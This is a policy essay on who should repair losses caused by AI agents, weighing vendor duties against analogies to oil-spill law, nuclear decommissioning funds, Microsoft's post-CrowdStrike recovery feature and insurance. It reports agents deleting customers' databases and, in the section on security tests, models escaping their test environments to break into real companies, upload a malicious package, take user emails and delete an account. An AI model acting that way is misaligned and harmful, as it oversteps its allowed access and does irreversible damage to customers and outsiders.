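Data protection law in the EU and Britain comes closest to imposing a duty to restore business records, and it covers the bookings because they contain clients' names and phone numbers. The GDPR requires the firm, the salons and AWS to be able to restore access to personal data, to the extent the risk makes this appropriate. The firm would also have to tell the salons about the loss without undue delay, and the salons might then have 72 hours to notify the regulator. However, fining a company for having no usable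 backup does not restore the bookings.

Restoring the data doesn't make up for every loss either. Railway returned PocketOS's data, which was worth far more to the company than a refund of its hosting fees, but this did not compensate Crane for the weekend spent rebuilding bookings by hand. In Lemkin's case, according to NDTV, Replit's chief executive promised a refund "for the trouble" and pointed out that users could restore a backup with one click. Unlike the refund, the backup had to exist before the agent made its mistake.

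## Should vendors of AI agents be required to hold the means of repair?

Today's contracts leave almost all repair to the customer, so a duty on vendors would need a new law or buyers with enough bargaining power to insist on it. People who want such a duty may mean anything from saving a copy of each file before an agent deletes it, which costs a vendor little, to keeping a team that rebuilds customers' databases, which could cost a small vendor more than it earns.

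### Five things a vendor could owe

The table lists possible duties, roughly from least to most demanding. The last column applies them to the hair salons' booking firm, whose agent deleted its data, leaving only a three-week-old copy.

| Duty | What the vendor provides | What it could have done for the booking firm |
|---|---|---|
| Undo built into the product | A copy of whatever the agent is about to delete or overwrite, stored where the agent can't delete it | Brought the bookings back in minutes, if the product could copy a database hosted by AWS |
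| A complete log of changes | Every command the agent ran and the values it replaced | Let the firm rebuild the lost records |
| An emergency contact | A person who answers within a promised time | Told the firm where copies might survive |
| Staff who help restore | Engineers who work with the customer until the system runs again | Shortened the rebuilding, which cost $20,000 |
| Money set aside | A fund or an insurance policy that pays for repair | Paid part of the $60,000 that the firm and the salons lost |

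A log that records only commands would show that the agent deleted the bookings, but not who had booked what. Recording the old values as well makes the log more useful for repair, but it also creates a second copy of the salons' client list, which is personal data that the vendor has to protect and eventually destroy.

The promised response time needs a careful definition too. Railway replied to PocketOS almost at once but took more than a day to say whether the data had survived, so a useful promise would set a deadline for that answer.

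### The arguments for a duty, and the replies

Some accidents will happen despite vendors' precautions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems, and adds that pre-release checks may not catch everything. This is a good reason for someone to be ready to repair the damage, but it doesn't follow that it should be the vendor.

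One reason to place this requirement on vendors is that they profit from their agents' autonomy. Customers pay for an agent that works while they do something else, and an agent that asked about every step would be harder to sell. But when an agent does damage, the customer bears the loss. A vendor that paid for some of the repairs would have a reason to add a confirmation step where the check was worth the delay.

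The vendor would probably pass the cost on, however, and careful customers would pay for careless ones. How much this matters depends on whether the vendor must help with recovery or compensate for losses. Suppose a vendor has a million customers who each pay $480 a year, and one customer in 2,000 suffers a serious deletion each year. If the vendor's engineers spend $5,000 worth of time on each of these 500 accidents, the cost is $2.5 million, or $2.50 per customer. If the vendor instead pays for losses of $60,000 each, the cost is $30 million, or $30 per customer. The figures are invented, but help is likely to be much cheaper than full compensation. A customer who tests backups every month would hardly notice an extra $2.50 a year but could reasonably resent $30.

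Vendors also see far more accidents than any one customer. A support engineer who had dealt with fifty deletions would probably think within minutes to check iCloud or the agent's session logs. Owners have used both to recover files they thought were lost.

Vendors reply that they often can't get into the damaged system. Cursor, for example, had no access to Railway's backups. This is a good objection to requiring vendors to restore the data, but it doesn't excuse them from giving advice. An engineer doesn't need to log in to anything to tell an owner where to look, what not to overwrite and what to ask the platform.

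It is also more efficient for a vendor to build an undo feature once than for a million customers to improvise their own. But to cover a customer's remote database as well as the files on a laptop, the vendor would need permission to copy that database, and permanent access of this kind is dangerous. In July 2021 criminals exploited a flaw in Kaseya software that IT support companies use to maintain their clients' computers, and spread ransomware to as many as 1,500 businesses. A vendor with permanent access to every customer's backups would be an even more attractive target. It would be safer for the customer to grant access after an accident, for a few hours and only to the systems that need repair. The vendor could also check that a separate backup exists without being able to open it.

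The strongest argument for a requirement is that small users may be unable to repair the damage themselves. A bank has database engineers and a recovery plan that its regulator makes it test, while the booking firm may have two programmers who have never restored anything. But if the firm expects rescue, it may stop making backups. A rule could guard against this by making the vendor pay only for losses that a sensible backup wouldn't have prevented. Rebuilding three weeks of bookings cost $20,000. With a daily backup that the agent couldn't delete, the firm would have had to rebuild only about one day's bookings, for roughly $950, so that is all the vendor would owe. The firm would still have a reason to make backups, but it would pay 95% of the bill, so the rule would do little for the small users it was meant to protect.

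Together, these arguments make a good case for requiring vendors to provide undo, logs and an emergency contact, and a reasonable case for requiring expert advice. They make a much weaker case for requiring vendors to pay business customers' losses, because those customers can usually avoid most of the loss themselves at low cost.

### Who can repair each kind of loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For AI agents, which company that is depends on the kind of loss.

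| Loss | Who can avoid or repair it most cheaply | Suitable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Files deleted from a user's computer | The vendor, whose software handles each command before it runs | Save a copy first |
| Storage deleted through a cloud platform's interface | The platform, which can delay the deletion for every customer at once | A waiting period, and a quick answer about surviving copies |
| Records wiped out by a valid command inside a database | The deployer, who knows which records matter and how old a copy may be | Separate, tested backups; the vendor supplies the log |
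| An owner locked out of a cloud account | The platform, since nobody else can return the account | Staffed account recovery with published waiting times; the deployer keeps its contact details working |
| Leaked data or a payment to a stranger | The deployer, by withholding the permission | Limits set beforehand; the vendor supplies approval steps that work |
| The same new mistake at many customers after a model update | The developer | Withdraw the update and warn vendors |

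A company that fills several roles would have several of these duties. Replit, as both vendor and platform, would have to provide the saved copy, the waiting period and the log. Cursor's maker would have fewer duties because it controls less.

Who is best placed to prevent a loss can also depend on the customer. It is reasonable to expect a firm with 40 clients to keep a separate backup and try restoring it. Few families do that with their photographs, and most wouldn't know how to check which folders an agent can delete. The vendor is therefore usually better placed to prevent consumers' losses, even those a business should prevent itself. The EU's new product liability rules make a similar distinction between consumers and businesses.

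### Oil companies and the worst-case spill

US oil pollution law comes closest to requiring a company to hold the means of repair in advance. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The act requires the owners and operators of tankers, and of facilities that could do substantial harm, to plan for a "worst case discharge". This means the loss of a tanker's entire cargo, or a facility's largest foreseeable spill, in bad weather.

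The plan must name a person with full authority to start the clean-up. The operator must also ensure, "by contract or other means", that private crews and equipment are available for the worst case. Most operators pay a retainer to a specialist such as the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which serves many companies, instead of buying their own skimmers and booms. In the busiest ports, Coast Guard rules for tankers require the first wave of equipment for a worst-case spill to arrive within 12 hours, with further waves at 36 and 60 hours. The act also provides for unannounced drills.

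Several of these ideas would suit AI agents: the duty begins before the accident, a small company can share a contractor with its competitors, and somebody has the authority to act at any hour. A group of small vendors could retain one team of database engineers, which none of them could afford alone.

But oil spills are much more alike than agent accidents. A crew that can clean up one tanker's oil can clean up another's, and it doesn't need access to anyone's computer systems. A tanker's worst case is also easy to calculate, since the owner knows how much oil is on board. The worst case for an agent depends on every credential it can find, and the vendor usually doesn't know what those are. The deployer may not either.

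In the oil law, Congress put the duty on the tanker's operator and didn't require the shipyard to keep skimmers ready. The closest equivalent of that operator is the deployer, who decides where the agent is used and what it can access. The law is therefore a good precedent for arranging repair in advance but a poor one for making the vendor do it, unless the vendor also runs the agent.

Regulators can approve a bad plan. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico discussed protecting walruses, which don't live there, and listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. BP's well blew out in April 2010, and oil flowed for 87 days. That July, four other oil companies pledged $1 billion for a shared system to contain deep-water blowouts. The law had required worst-case planning for 20 years, but the equipment that mattered most did not exist until after the accident.

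### Nuclear plants and money the operator can't spend

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long made emergency planning a condition of operating a large reactor. Before it grants a licence, it must find reasonable assurance that protective measures "can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Its standards cover staff, equipment, public warnings, exercises, and general plans for recovery and people's return to the area.

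It also makes operators save for dismantling the plant. Under its formula, the minimum for a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, is $105 million in 1986 dollars, adjusted for later rises in the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. An operator can pay into a fund while the plant runs, but the money must be outside the operator's administrative control, so it should still be there for the clean-up if the company goes bankrupt.

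A separate rule for accidents at the site itself requires operators to carry $1.06 billion of property insurance, or as much as they can buy if that is less. After a serious accident, the insurance money must pay first for making the reactor stable, then for decontamination, and only then for the owner's other losses.

This order of payment is a good idea for AI agents. A fund that paid for restoration before lost profits would get the salons' bookings back sooner and might reduce later claims. Keeping the money outside the vendor's control would also help if the vendor were a start-up that closed a week after the accident.

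The comparison is weaker on cost. Every reactor will eventually need dismantling, and engineers can estimate the cost from its type and size. Most agents will never cause a serious loss, and the losses that do occur range from a few minutes' work to a bankrupt company. OpenAI or Google could easily pay a fixed deposit large enough to cover the worst accidents, but the same deposit could shut out every small competitor. Evacuation plans also differ from restoring data, because they protect people without returning the plant to its earlier state. The duty again falls mainly on the operator, not on the company that designed the reactor.

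### The repair feature Microsoft built after CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed every time they started and so couldn't receive the correction. Technicians had to go to these machines, start them in a special mode and delete a file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to enter a 48-digit key. CrowdStrike knew almost immediately how to repair the damage, but it took days to get the repair to the machines.

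Microsoft announced a feature called quick machine recovery that November and released it in 2025. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it switches to a small recovery system stored separately from the main one. The recovery system connects to the internet, sends Microsoft details of the fault and looks for a fix. If Microsoft has one, the computer installs it and restarts without a technician on site. Administrators can rehearse the process in a test mode. At launch, Microsoft turned the feature on by default for home users and left it off for businesses until an administrator enabled it.

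Microsoft, as the platform owner, built a single recovery system for faults that any vendor might cause, including vendors that can't access a crashed machine. The system also doesn't depend on the software that has failed. Both features would be useful after an agent's mistake, and the choice given to businesses partly addresses the concern about standing access.

The method works because a bad update breaks millions of machines in the same way, so one fix repairs them all. The damage done by an agent can differ each time. It may delete the salons' bookings in one case and overwrite a law firm's contracts in another, and Microsoft can't publish a fix that contains the lost data. The feature can make a computer start again, but it can't restore data that no longer exists anywhere.

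No law required Microsoft to build the feature or Railway to extend soft delete after the PocketOS accident. Opponents of a legal duty could cite both as evidence that companies improve without one. But both improvements came after customers had suffered and the accidents had drawn worldwide attention. A vendor whose agent ruins one hairdresser's records faces much less pressure. Microsoft also used its contracts to require, from April 2025, that security vendors in its partner programme test their incident response and release updates gradually. A platform could make similar demands of any vendor whose agent it lets in.

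### Outsiders whose systems were entered during tests

Contracts and product terms don't help people who never dealt with the vendor. In 2026 several AI models broke into the systems of such outsiders during security tests provided by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test how well their models can hack. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but Irregular's test environment had an internet connection that should not have been open, and some of them reached real companies.

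Anthropic began checking its old tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents by the next day and contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. On 30 July Anthropic was "working with them to remediate" and still trying to reach the third. The report does not explain what the remediation involved or who paid for it.

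In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. PyPI's own security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic later told PyPI's staff what had happened and gave them technical details to help identify the attack.

In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and which it found in August. It said that it had notified all affected parties. According to the assessment, one model downloaded the email addresses of every user of a real company's app and deleted a user's account. In the January incident, another model changed a system's settings to make the system easier to enter. An engineer can reverse the settings change and may be able to restore the account, but can't undo the disclosure of the email addresses.

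Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Google as saying, "We ensured the three entities were made aware". Google also said that the incidents caused no damage and that it had worked with the testing company to change the tests. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought public disclosure necessary. Even if nothing was damaged, each company still had to change passwords and find out what the model had seen.

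Meta confirmed a similar case in August and told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In September, Ball (2026) complained in the newsletter *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta had devoted only fifteen words to the website its model breached. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the affected parties had been notified and that the company was "continuing to work to address any impact".

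All four companies say more about notification and changes to the tests than about repair. Some repair may have happened privately, since a victim may not want its name or weaknesses in the news.

The notifications also came late. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July dated from April. In the Google case, Irregular said it notified the developers in late July, roughly two months after the event (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A 48-hour soft delete or two weeks of nightly backups would have expired long before then, so prompt notice is part of what outsiders need to repair the damage.

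Outsiders need different help than customers do. A company that has just discovered a break-in by a model may not want the developer's engineers to help, because it has good reason not to give the developer further access. It would benefit more from a record of everything the model did on its systems and money to hire an investigator it trusts. The developer can easily supply the record, because it has the transcripts. Those transcripts can also contain other victims' secrets, so it would save time if companies agreed in advance on how to share such evidence, as Irregular wants them to.

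The case for a strict duty is much stronger here than for an agent that a customer chose and set up. The developer ran the model, picked the testing company and removed some of the usual safeguards, while the outsider had no chance to refuse, limit the credentials or read any terms. The developer is in the position of the tanker's operator. Before a test, it could plan for a worst case in which the model reaches the open internet, and have investigators on retainer. Under the oil law, victims can also turn to a national fund, financed largely by taxes on oil, if the responsible company hasn't settled their claim within 90 days. A similar fund could help when nobody can tell whose model caused the damage.

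Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to containment and disclosure than to repair. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Disclosure rules may miss smaller cases. LawAI, a legal research group, looked at whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Given the limited financial harm and lack of injuries, LawAI thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The theft of a few hundred records from a small company would be even less likely to meet that condition.

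### Could insurance do the job instead?

Insurance spreads the cost of rare accidents and pays without anyone having to prove the vendor at fault, at least when it covers the policyholder's own losses. Many cyber policies also include a hotline and specialists on retainer. A business with such a policy already gets an emergency contact, some expert help and money from its insurer, which are three of the five things a vendor could owe.

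The policy has to cover the kind of event that caused the loss, though. Some policies pay for restoring data only after an attack. Nobody attacked the booking firm, so it would need a policy that also covers accidental system failures or mistakes by authorised users. If that policy paid restoration costs above a $10,000 deductible but not clients' claims, the firm would receive $10,000 towards a combined loss of $60,000.

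The salons' $40,000 is a matter for liability insurance. The standard American general liability policy helps little because it doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so after the same accident one firm may be covered while another with an otherwise similar policy is not.

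Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025 the company Armilla has offered a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when first tested, for example when a chatbot's rate of correct answers drops from 95% to 85%. Such a policy is poorly suited to a sudden deletion, because an agent that makes one disastrous mistake in 10,000 tasks may be performing exactly as well as it did in the tests.

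Insurers also worry about many claims at once, because thousands of customers may use the same model. Parametrix, a company that models such losses, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. A faulty update to a popular coding agent could cause similar losses at much smaller companies with less insurance.

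Insurance can do more for careful users than a flat duty on vendors can. An insurer can charge less to a deployer that keeps a separate backup and has recently restored from it, and refuse to cover one that lets its agent delete every copy. It could offer vendors a similar discount for building in undo. But an insurer can't create a backup after the accident, and it can't pay an outsider on behalf of a developer that never bought a policy. Governments could make liability insurance compulsory for tests that could reach other people's systems, as most countries do for cars, so that the victim's compensation doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.
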